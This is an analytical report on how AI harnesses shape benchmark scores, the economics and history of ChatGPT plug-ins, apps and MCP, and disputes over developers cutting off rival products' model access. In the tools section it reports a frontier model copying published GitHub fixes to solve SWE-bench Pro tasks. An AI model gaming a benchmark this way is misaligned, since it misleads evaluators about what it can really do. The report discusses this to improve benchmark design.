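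The harness also affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, although its scores in the two harnesses were only 1.5 points apart. GLM-5.3, by contrast, used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses. A strong core model may get similar results in a plain harness but use far more tokens.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. The benchmark is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human player.

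When the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the official leaderboard did not allow harnesses built for the games. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the foundation wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, without the human intelligence that goes into a specialised system. In testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

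In July, OpenAI objected that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness was holding its models back, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

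OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and uses both settings in its own products, so it argued that tests should use them too.

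Chollet accepted part of the argument. In his reply, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings open to every customer of a developer's API, the interface through which outside software uses a model. He conceded that different settings for different developers could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

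ARC Prize therefore tested Astra both ways. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and it carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness retains the model's hidden reasoning and uses the developer's own compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on games that are not public, at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

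| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows, but the gap is large in every row, ranging from 35.9 points at maximum effort to 80.5 points at low effort. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did far better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

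Reasoning effort changed scores by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but only about three in the Provider Adapter. Extra reasoning may have partly made up for what the Standard harness discarded, although the low score at low effort does not fit a simple pattern. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7%.

OpenAI and ARC Prize drew different conclusions from the scores. OpenAI cited the 99.9% on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, and announced that the model had reached the top of the benchmark. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well one model does with the features its developer designed for it. It expects a future AGI to be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but did not claim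 that it was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the real world.

The harness accounts for only part of the 99.9% that TNW attributes to it. The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games. It removes a handicap by preserving the model's own reasoning, since the people who set the human baseline could also remember what they had just been thinking. By contrast, people had built a solution into the hand-made harness that took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game.

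With both models in the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 54.9 points from the improved core. The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which mixed the effect of the better core with that of a better harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

### Tools and third-party plug-ins

Most of these experiments replace a whole harness, which changes the instructions, memory and tools together. To measure what one tool adds, researchers have to add or remove it while keeping the model and the rest of the harness fixed. Schick and colleagues did this with Toolformer's calculator in 2023, but there are fewer such results for current systems.

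Zhang and colleagues report that adding WarpGrep, a code-search component from neither Anthropic nor MiniMax, raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points. That was enough to reverse the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5, but the effect is much smaller than most differences between whole harnesses. Removing tools can also help. They cite the hosting company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to two, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

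A tool can also raise a score by giving the model the answer. While revising SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied published fixes from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Some of the earlier differences between harnesses on this benchmark could have the same cause, if only some harnesses gave models web access.

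Code tools also make it harder to tell what a score measures. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, the model built a route finder, then added programs to handle combat and predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together. It does not treat them as comparable with human scores, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

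Benchmark designers often block access to outside services to prevent cheating and keep comparisons fair. The revised SWE-Bench Pro lets a system contact only its core model during a task. ARC Prize leaves code execution and web search off by default. Programming tasks also come with the files a system needs, so a plug-in for air fares or company records would not raise the score.

These results are therefore mostly about harnesses and provide little evidence about the value of third-party plug-ins. Benchmarks with real outside tools, such as MCP-Universe, come closer to measuring that value, but they mainly compare models. A direct test would run the same model and harness on a sample of ordinary users' requests, first without a plug-in and then with it.

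## Opening the core to outside developers: economics and record

Benchmarks provide little evidence of what third-party plug-ins are worth, so the case for letting outside developers attach them is mostly economic. Many separate attempts at each part of a system should produce better parts than one company would make alone. A product with many users also attracts developers, whose work may attract more users. OpenAI has tested both ideas in public since March 2023, with a series of extension formats for ChatGPT.

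### The value of trying many versions

Baldwin and Clark (2006) write in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* that engineers divide a design into modules to manage complexity, let people work in parallel and allow for an uncertain future. Their economic theory builds on the last purpose. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) treat a module as an option in the financial sense, because designers may replace it with a better version but do not have to.

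Suppose a company with a working design tries a new one. The new design's value relative to the old one, X, follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the new design is worse, the company keeps the old one and loses only the cost of the attempt. Its expected gain before costs is therefore the average of max(X, 0), which is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ.

If the company tries several designs, it keeps the best one. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* uses Q(k) for the expected best outcome of k parallel attempts. With ten attempts, the expected gain is about 1.54 standard deviations (σ).

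Now divide the design into nine equally important modules whose values add up to the value of the whole. Each accounts for a ninth of the variance, σ²/9, so its standard deviation is σ/3. If the company makes ten versions of every module and keeps the best of each, it can expect to gain

9 × 1.54 × σ/3 ≈ 4.6σ

The gain is three times as large because the company can combine the best parts of different attempts. Ten versions of each of nine modules can be combined in a billion ways, compared with only ten options from ten complete designs. If σ is worth $1 million and a complete design costs $100,000 to try, ten complete designs bring a net gain of about $540,000. Spending the same amount on modules, which each cost a ninth as much to try, brings about $3.6 million, before the cost of dividing the design into modules.

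Clark and Baldwin also consider how visible a module is. Designers of other modules must follow the rules a visible module sets but can ignore what happens inside a hidden one. MCP's message format is highly visible, because changing it can force the makers of clients and servers to change their software too. A flight search tool is hidden, so its maker can rewrite it every week without anyone else having to do anything, and experiments with it take much less work.

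A company could make all 90 module versions itself, but if it opens the product, outside developers pay for the versions they build. When Expedia and Kayak each built a flight search for ChatGPT, they paid for the development, and OpenAI's users could choose between them. Each further attempt at the same module adds less, however. Going from ten attempts to 20 raises the expected best result from 1.54 to 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and 100 attempts raise it only to 2.51. A nineteenth tool for sending Gmail messages is therefore likely to be worth less than the first tool for a task that has none.

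### When the parts depend on each other

The 4.6σ figure assumes that the modules are independent, meaning that a better version of one adds the same value whichever versions of the others it is used with. Developers who train a model and a harness together break this assumption. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that used OpenAI's own features. The best harness for one model may be a poor choice for another.

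To allow for this, suppose a share r of the variance comes from how well the parts fit together, and testing a module separately doesn't reveal the fit. Choosing each module separately then gains √(1 − r) × 4.6σ. If fit accounts for half of the variance, the gain falls to about 3.3σ. Trying ten complete systems still gains 1.54σ, because testing a complete system also tests the fit. In this example, choosing modules separately gains more until fit accounts for eight-ninths of the variance.

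The interaction between model and harness accounted for 11% of the variance between systems in the grid by Dan and colleagues, and 9% in the grid by Zhang and colleagues. At 10%, nine modules would still gain about 4.4σ. This estimate is rough because both grids were small and neither varied third-party plug-ins. The objection is probably strongest for harnesses, which developers often tune to a particular model. It is weaker for a flight search, which returns the same fares whichever model calls it.

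Research on other products also finds benefits from integration. *Does Opening a Platform Stimulate Innovation?*, a study of handheld computers, found that systemic innovations benefited from tight, integrated control. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* used a simulation to look for the right number of modules. Dividing a system too finely made its development unstable, but with too few modules, designers risked searching too little and settling too early on an inferior design.

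Fast progress in core models complicates the choice for customers. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can either deploy an AI system now or run a pilot and decide later. If the firm expects moderate progress, a modular system is attractive because the firm can upgrade parts of it. If it expects very fast progress, the pilot becomes even more attractive because it doesn't tie the firm to today's architecture. As expected progress increases, the modularity needed to justify deployment therefore falls and then rises. This pattern comes from numerical examples, and the paper does not claim that it always holds.

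### How users and developers attract each other

A product has network effects when each additional participant makes it more valuable to others. A platform can have them because users attract developers, whose plug-ins attract more users. Suppose that every million users attract ten new plug-ins, and every plug-in attracts 50,000 new users. The first million users then lead to another 500,000, who lead to another 250,000, and so on up to a total of two million. If each plug-in attracts only 1,000 users, the total stops at about 1.01 million.

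ChatGPT has enough users to attract developers. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) told developers they could reach more than 800 million people, and by September 2026 OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number at 1.2 billion a week. There is much less reason to think that plug-ins attracted those users. The programmer Simon Willison, in his notes on OpenAI's October 2025 keynote, recorded Altman's figures of 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in 2025. OpenAI closed its first plug-in store in the middle of that period, and the number of users kept growing.

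The total number of users is also a poor measure of what a developer can expect. If one user in 10,000 opens a plug-in, an audience of 800 million yields 80,000 users. The developer needs people to find the plug-in, try it and come back.

### Granting access and giving up control

A company can open a platform without giving up control of it. In *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (2010), Kevin Boudreau distinguished between giving outsiders access to make products for a platform and giving up control of the platform itself. He studied 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004. Giving independent hardware developers more access sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times, depending on how much access the owner granted and how. Giving up control as well had a much smaller additional effect.

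These were hardware makers of an earlier period, so the fivefold figure is not a forecast for AI plug-ins. The distinction is still useful, because an AI company can open its core model in several ways that leave it with different amounts of control:

| Form of openness | What outside developers can do | What the core model's developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Paid API | Use the model inside their own products | The model, the price and the terms of use |
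| Reviewed directory | Offer their services inside the developer's product | Which services it admits and how users find them |
| Open protocol | Connect a service to any application that supports the protocol | The rules of its own application |
| Published weights | Run and modify their own copies of the model | Future models and the licence |

Companies often combine an open protocol with a directory they control. OpenAI built its 2025 apps on MCP, an open protocol, but it decides which apps enter its directory. In *The Birth of a New Platform*, Haldar built a simple app and found that OpenAI had added its own conventions to MCP. An app that followed them would work in ChatGPT, but another MCP application would have to adopt the same conventions to display it properly. Control over a protocol therefore matters less if one company controls the most popular application that uses it.

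Parker and Van Alstyne (2013), in *Innovation, Openness & Platform Control*, point out that opening a platform makes it easier for developers to build on it but harder for the owner to charge for access.

Outsiders may also want a say in how the platform changes. *From proprietary to collective governance* found that opening access did not bring in outside contributors when it was unclear who led the platform. Outside contributions increased after the participants set up a structured process for making joint decisions. This doesn't contradict Boudreau, because the two studies looked at different kinds of work. A company that helps build a platform has more reason to ask for a share of control than one that sells a device for it, which needs access and some stability.

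### Plug-ins and GPTs, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT in March 2023, with three of its own and 11 from partner companies, according to Every's *OpenAI: the Next Tech Giant?*. Its own plug-ins let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and search a user's documents. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT plugins*, gave restaurant searches on OpenTable as an example of what outside developers could add. He thought the feature could launch a thousand start-ups or make them obsolete.

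ChatGPT plugins used a simple, public format. Anderson (2023), in *Peeking under the hood with ChatGPT plugins*, described its two files: a manifest that resembled an app store listing and a machine-readable description of the service's API. He saw no lock-in, since anyone could read both files. But few other products had enough users to make the format worth supporting, and developers built mainly for ChatGPT.

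The best-known judgement on the plug-ins' popularity comes second-hand from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Raza Habib, who ran the software company Humanloop, met Altman with about 20 other developers in 2023 and published a summary, *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*. The page now contains only a notice that Habib removed the content at OpenAI's request, but Dart's *What I learned from making a top ChatGPT plugin* preserves the relevant passage. According to that passage, usage suggested that plug-ins other than browsing did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that not enough people wanted them and kept using them. Altman reportedly thought that many developers who asked to have their apps inside ChatGPT really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps.

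This is Habib's paraphrase, although later articles quoted it as Altman's own words. Dart, a maker of project management software, adds that Altman later effectively retracted the remarks and that OpenAI was still widening access to plug-ins. Even so, the reported remark came from someone with access to the usage data.

Dart's plug-in brought a steady but slowly falling number of sign-ups, and those users were less likely to stay than its other customers, partly because many had only been curious. Getting into the store was also difficult. Dart's developer found that the requirements were spread across at least six places and that some contradicted others, then learned of more, unwritten requirements during the review.

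In November 2023, OpenAI introduced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can customise with instructions and files, without programming. Developers could also give a GPT "actions", which call an outside API much as a plug-in did. Vumetric's *OpenAI confirms it's not killing off ChatGPT plugins for now* (2023) reports that OpenAI advised developers to convert their plug-ins into actions. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI removed plug-ins from ChatGPT's home screen on the day of the announcement, which made them much harder to find.

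The GPT Store opened in January 2024 with hundreds of thousands of GPTs. OpenAI then stopped new conversations with plug-ins on 19 March and ended existing ones on 9 April. It said it did this because users and builders had adopted GPTs, and it counted just over 1,000 plug-ins in the old store. GPTs were easier to make, since a GPT could consist of a paragraph of instructions while a plug-in needed a working service behind it. The larger number of GPTs mainly reflects this difference and does not measure how many people used them.

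Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* reports that OpenAI also said GPTs had "full feature parity" with plug-ins. Some developers disagreed, and the two did differ in at least one way. According to Timms (2026), in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, users had been able to enable three plug-ins in a conversation and let the model combine them, but each GPT worked separately. A user planning a trip could therefore no longer add a flight search, a restaurant guide and a calendar to the same chat.

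### Apps and the return of plug-ins, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI tried again in October 2025 with apps and the Apps SDK, a set of tools for building them. Unlike the plug-ins, the apps could show their own interactive interfaces in the chat, such as a map of homes for sale or a playlist. The first partners were Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Figma, Expedia, Spotify and Zillow. Zeff (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Nick Turley on transforming ChatGPT into an operating system* that Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wanted to turn the chatbot into a kind of operating system full of third-party apps.

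Users could call an app by name, and ChatGPT could suggest one that seemed relevant. The suggestions soon caused trouble because they looked like ads. TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* reports that Turley denied running any ads, and that OpenAI admitted it had fallen short and promised better controls. Suggestions help people find apps they don't know about, but they also interrupt conversations when nobody has asked for an app.

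In December 2025, OpenAI opened an app directory and began accepting submissions for review. Three months later the directory had more than 300 integrations, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026), which drew on interviews with app makers, called the start sluggish. It found that the integrations were hard to see in ChatGPT and that partner companies had limited what their own apps could do.

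PYMNTS's summary of the Bloomberg report, *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps*, lists more complaints from partners. The apps had sent them little traffic, OpenAI was slow to approve submissions, and some partners received little data about how people used their apps. Some had held back functions to keep their direct relationship with customers and handle payments themselves. Some also found that people hesitated to give an AI assistant their credit card details. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was still at an early stage and that parts of the developer experience needed to improve.

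By then OpenAI had already changed its shopping plans. It had intended to sell products through a checkout in ChatGPT, but on 11 March 2026 it said it would focus on retailers' own apps, which would give retailers more control over purchases.

The word "plug-in" returned in the summer. According to Timms, OpenAI replaced the app directory with a Plugin Directory on 9 July 2026. It contains apps, templates for apps, and skills, which are packaged instructions for a task. Timms co-founded Drag, whose email software is in the directory, so he has an interest in its success. OpenAI had already used "plugins" in its *ChatGPT Business* release notes (2026) in June, in connection with its coding product Codex. The broader name suits a directory that no longer contains only apps, though this may not have been OpenAI's reason for choosing it.

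On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added plug-in extensions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe interactive panels, sidebar views, and viewers or editors for particular file types. A designer could open a drawing beside the conversation, select part of it and ask the model to change it. Plug-ins can also start an automated task when something changes in a connected service. According to Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT*, the earlier connections fetched data but did not bring the app itself into ChatGPT. OpenAI also promised developers clearer feedback during review and better recommendations in the directory, addressing two of the complaints from March. It is too early for usage figures to show whether the changes worked.

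Another announcement that day reversed the arrangement. Shipper (2026) reports in *Vibe Check* that subscribers can now use part of their ChatGPT allowance in other companies' products, starting with about 15 partners. More than three years after the meeting with Altman, OpenAI was offering developers an easier way to include ChatGPT in their apps.

### MCP's adoption and governance

MCP developed differently because its users did not depend on a single product. OpenAI adopted Anthropic's protocol in its products in 2025, Google runs MCP servers for some of its services, and code editors such as Cursor can connect to MCP servers. Timms reports that Drag built one server with 47 tools that works in both ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can therefore build once for MCP and reach several companies' users. The 2023 plug-in format also allowed this, but it seldom happened.

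In December 2025, Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the nonprofit Linux Foundation. In Boudreau's terms, Anthropic first granted access and then gave up some control. OpenAI had built its apps on MCP two months earlier, so the transfer can't explain why Anthropic's largest rivals adopted the protocol. The transfer may matter more for keeping them on MCP, since a company that has rebuilt its products around a protocol will worry about who can change it.

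Shared governance doesn't stop a large company from moving ahead of the standard. The automated tasks that OpenAI announced in September 2026 use MCP Events, which Punto Informatico describes as a specification that is still a proposal. If many developers build for ChatGPT's version first, the foundation will have less freedom to choose another.

Counts of MCP servers overstate how much people use them. In *MCP-Eco* (2026), Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues collected 78,302 candidate servers from directories, package registries and code searches. They then searched the configuration files of public software projects for entries naming a server for an AI application to connect to. They found 9,200 entries and could match 5,975 of them to a candidate server. Removing repeats left 5,138 distinct pairs of a project and a server.

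At most 6.6% of the candidates appear in a matched configuration, assuming every pair involves a different server. The share is lower if several projects use the same server. Counting every unmatched entry as another server on the list would raise the maximum to only about 11%.

These percentages cover only MCP use in public code. A person who connects a server to Claude Desktop at home doesn't usually publish the configuration, and a company that uses MCP internally may never do so. A server can also appear in a configuration file without anyone running it. Tounoussi and colleagues warn that some of their candidates may not be real servers and that they haven't measured how accurate the matches are. The data supports the conclusion that most listed servers have no visible users in public projects, but it can't show how many have no users at all.

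### Why few people used the stores

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, said the 2023 plug-ins "didn't work at all because the models weren't ready" (The Decoder, *OpenAI cofounder envisions "almost no interface" future where nobody learns software anymore*). Rickard listed the same problem at the time in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, noting that GPT-4 sometimes picked the wrong plug-in and could not reliably carry out a series of calls.

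Brockman's explanation probably accounts for part of what happened in 2023, but several facts count against it as the main explanation. GPT-4 also ran the browsing tool and the code interpreter, and some people used those every day. Models then improved greatly, yet Bloomberg still found weak uptake in March 2026. The partners' complaints were about traffic, approval and data, and had little to do with models calling the wrong app. Brockman also has a reason to prefer this explanation, because it implies that better models have solved the problem.

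Rickard's list also includes the chat interface. People who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, and people who don't may find it hard to steer a model by typing. Choosing an aeroplane seat, for example, is much easier on a seat map than in text. The 2025 apps partly tested this explanation by adding maps and other visual elements. Uptake remained weak, so a better interface was not enough, although the apps were also hard to find and often had limited functions. The panels that OpenAI added in September 2026 will be a better test if partners put their full services into them.

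A third possibility is that ChatGPT's built-in features already did most of what people wanted. Willison, in a note also titled *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, wrote that he used browsing and the code interpreter daily but had not found a third-party plug-in that he kept using. That is one programmer's experience, but it matches Altman's reported exception for browsing. Timms's comparison of old plug-ins with their replacements also supports this explanation. Browsing, reading PDFs and analysing data are now built into ChatGPT, while email, customer records and project management still need a connection to another service.

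ChatGPT's built-in features explain why whole categories of plug-in disappeared, but not why people made little use of apps for booking hotels or finding homes. ChatGPT can't replace Booking.com's reservations or Zillow's listings. Its apps for these services have to compete with the companies' own websites and phone apps, which people already know how to use and which usually offer more functions.

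Those companies have good reasons to keep their ChatGPT apps limited. A travel company that lets people complete a booking in ChatGPT may gain a sale, but it risks giving OpenAI the customer's attention, payment details and next visit. OpenAI could also change the terms or withdraw access later. A better model or interface would make the company's app more useful, but it would also make ChatGPT a stronger rival for the customer. This conflict explains the limited apps of 2026 better than unreliable models do. It is less of a problem for connections to email or company records, where the customer has already paid for the service and wants to use it from another place.

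## Cutting off outside developers, and competition law

A travel company that distrusts ChatGPT can keep its best functions on its own website. A coding editor that runs on another company's core model has less protection, because the model's developer can raise its price, hold back the newest version or end the contract. The developer often sells its own coding product too. Since June 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted access for products that competed with theirs, and OpenAI has reversed one of those decisions.

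### Why a developer might help a competitor

Economists use the term "complementors" for companies whose products make a platform more useful. Joseph Farrell and Philip Weiser argued in 2003 that a platform owner normally gains when its complementors do well, even if it sells a competing product. Better complementary products make people willing to pay more for the platform, so the owner can charge more for it.

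Suppose a user would pay $30 a month for a model with the developer's own editor, and $40 for the same model with a better editor from an outside company. Either editor costs $5 a month to run. If the developer allows only its own editor, it can earn at most $25 a month from this user. If it also allows outside editors, and competition keeps their price at $5, it can charge up to $35 for the model and earn up to $10 more.

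Farrell and Weiser list eight exceptions, several of which could apply to AI. One is a limit on the platform's price. If a regulator capped the price of the model at $15, the developer would earn $15 by opening it to other editors and $25 by selling the $30 bundle, so it would prefer to shut them out. No regulator caps the price of AI models, but a flat-rate subscription has a similar effect as long as the developer offers it, because the developer can't charge heavy users more.

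Another exception is potential competition. The maker of a popular code editor can steer its users to other models or help build one. Cursor did both. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists Cursor's own models among those it offers, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, reports that Cursor released Grok 4.5 jointly with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in July 2026. The model owner and the developer may also fail to agree on how to share the gains, or the owner may misjudge its interests.

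The $35 in the example also depends on the model developer having no close rivals. If other models are nearly as good, competition limits what the developer can charge, so it collects less of the benefit from a good editor and has less reason to help outside developers. But competition also makes cutting them off more costly, because if the developer shuts out a popular editor, the editor's users can move to another model.

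A developer can put pressure on a competitor without cutting it off. Suppose an outside code editor charges $20 a month and pays the developer $12 of that for the model, which leaves $8 for everything else. The developer also sells its own coding agent for $20. If it raises the model fee to $18 and keeps its own price at $20, the editor has $2 left. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. The developer can have the same effect by selling a subscription that includes far more use of the model than the same money would buy through the API.

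### What happened on Amazon and Android

Amazon runs a marketplace for outside merchants and also sells goods itself. Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu followed more than 160,000 of the merchants' products and found that Amazon had started selling about 3% of them within ten months. It tended to choose products with high sales and good reviews, and to avoid those that took a lot of work to sell. Its entry lowered shipping costs and increased demand for the products, but the affected merchants became less likely to expand on the site.

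Wen Wen and Feng Zhu studied how Android developers reacted when Google seemed likely to release a competing app. The developers updated the threatened apps less often and raised their prices. Once Google entered, they cut updates further and raised prices more. They also shifted their efforts to new apps and to ones that Google didn't threaten. Wen and Zhu say this may have reduced wasted work, because many of the threatened apps already did similar things.

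Customers can therefore benefit when a platform owner enters a market, even if outside businesses lose. The Android results also suggest that the threat of entry alone changes what outside developers build. But Amazon's merchants and Google's app developers could keep selling on the platform after the owner entered. A coding editor cut off from a core model loses a major part of its product, so these studies may understate the harm from a cut-off.

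### Telling the explanations apart

Companies that restrict access usually give cost, safety or a breach of their terms as the reason. Their competitors tend to suspect rivalry. Each explanation leads to different expectations about whom the developer restricts and when:

| Explanation | What the developer would be likely to do | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Sell access at a price that covers the cost, whoever made the product | The cost of serving similar users in its own product and in outside ones |
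| Safety | Restrict every customer that poses the same risk | Risk assessments from before the decision |
| Breach of terms | Identify the breach and treat other offenders the same way | Usage logs and a record of earlier enforcement |
| Rivalry | Act when a customer becomes a competitor or joins one | Internal plans and messages about the decision |

Most of this evidence is private, but the public can examine when a company made a decision, how it treated similar customers and what happens when circumstances change.

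### Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf makes a coding editor that competes with Claude Code. Shortly after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company for $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice. Windsurf's customers could still use Claude with their own API keys, in which case Anthropic billed them directly.

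Anthropic first attributed the decision to limited capacity. Its spokesperson Steve Mnich said it was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships", in a TechCrunch report quoted by The American Bazaar. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the reported takeover was the main reason, saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that Anthropic was also short of computing power. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

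Rivalry is the best explanation, since Kaplan gave it himself. The shortage was probably real too, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic cut off Windsurf and not Cursor, a similar editor. Later events also point to rivalry, because Windsurf got Claude back after OpenAI's purchase fell through in July 2025 and the start-up Cognition bought Windsurf instead.

### Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2025

Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 1 August. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had violated Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude Code ahead of GPT-5's launch. Those terms bar customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service, according to the Wired report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

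OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and requests for harmful material. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI called such comparisons "industry standard" and said Anthropic's decision to cut off its access was disappointing. Anthropic agreed that the comparisons are normal and, according to The Decoder, promised to keep API access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

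The dispute therefore depends on whether OpenAI did more than benchmark Claude. If its engineers only measured Claude's answers, Anthropic punished a use that it says it allows. If they used Claude Code to write parts of a competing product, or used Claude's answers to improve GPT-5, they broke the terms. Usage logs could show what they did, but neither company has published any. Even with logs, a breach would be hard to separate from OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic, because the rule applies only to competitors.

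### Anthropic and outside harnesses, January to May 2026

The next dispute was about price. Anthropic's subscriptions let a customer use Claude heavily for a flat monthly fee, while the API charges for every token. Some outside harnesses, such as OpenCode, let people log in with a Claude subscription and so pay the flat fee. Anthropic began blocking these logins in January 2026, saying that its terms had never allowed them and that problems with the traffic were hard to diagnose.

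In April Anthropic applied the restriction to OpenClaw, whose agents can work for hours without a person present. Users could still run OpenClaw on Claude if they paid according to usage. Cherny said Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for the way people used such tools. In May the company announced a separate monthly credit for this kind of use.

Cost explains much of this. At $10 per million tokens, a $200 subscription covers 20 million tokens. A person who types requests during the working day might use five million, while an agent that runs through the night might use 60 million, worth $600. Anthropic limits how much each subscriber can use, but a company can afford generous limits only if most customers stay well below them. Charging for use, and later offering a credit, also fits the aim of covering costs.

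Rivalry may still have played a part, because people who worked interactively in Anthropic's own Claude Code kept the flat rate. The different treatment could be fair if Claude Code costs less to serve, for instance because it reuses more of the computation already done on a long conversation. Cost figures for equally heavy users of Claude Code and OpenCode would show whether the difference in price matches a difference in cost.

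### OpenAI and Cursor, August to December 2026

SpaceX, which had already absorbed Musk's xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed 12 November as the last day and ruled out supplying any future models, including Astra. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for.

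OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't be confident SpaceX, which now owns both Twitter and xAI, would keep to its terms. It said Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company. It also cited Musk's testimony earlier in 2026, when he admitted that xAI had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI added that it was more accountable for how customers used Astra because of the model's capabilities.

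Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). He said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's traffic. The market research firm IDC (2026) saw the decision as competitive because it removed a leading alternative to OpenAI's Codex. IDC also thought the decision gave SpaceX more reason to combine Cursor with Grok.

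The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended the access, and according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* it set no new deadline. On 2 December it announced an agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The Next Web's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement places stronger protections on the use of its models and their output, and that technical progress by both teams had made the deal possible. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

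Fear of a breach fits this sequence fairly well. OpenAI acted when Cursor's owner changed, named earlier breaches, and came back once it had new protections. But the breaches it named were by other companies under the same owner, and it did not accuse Cursor of any. Safety is a weaker explanation because OpenAI gave notice on all its models, including older ones that it sold freely elsewhere. Safety may have mattered more in the decision to withhold Astra.

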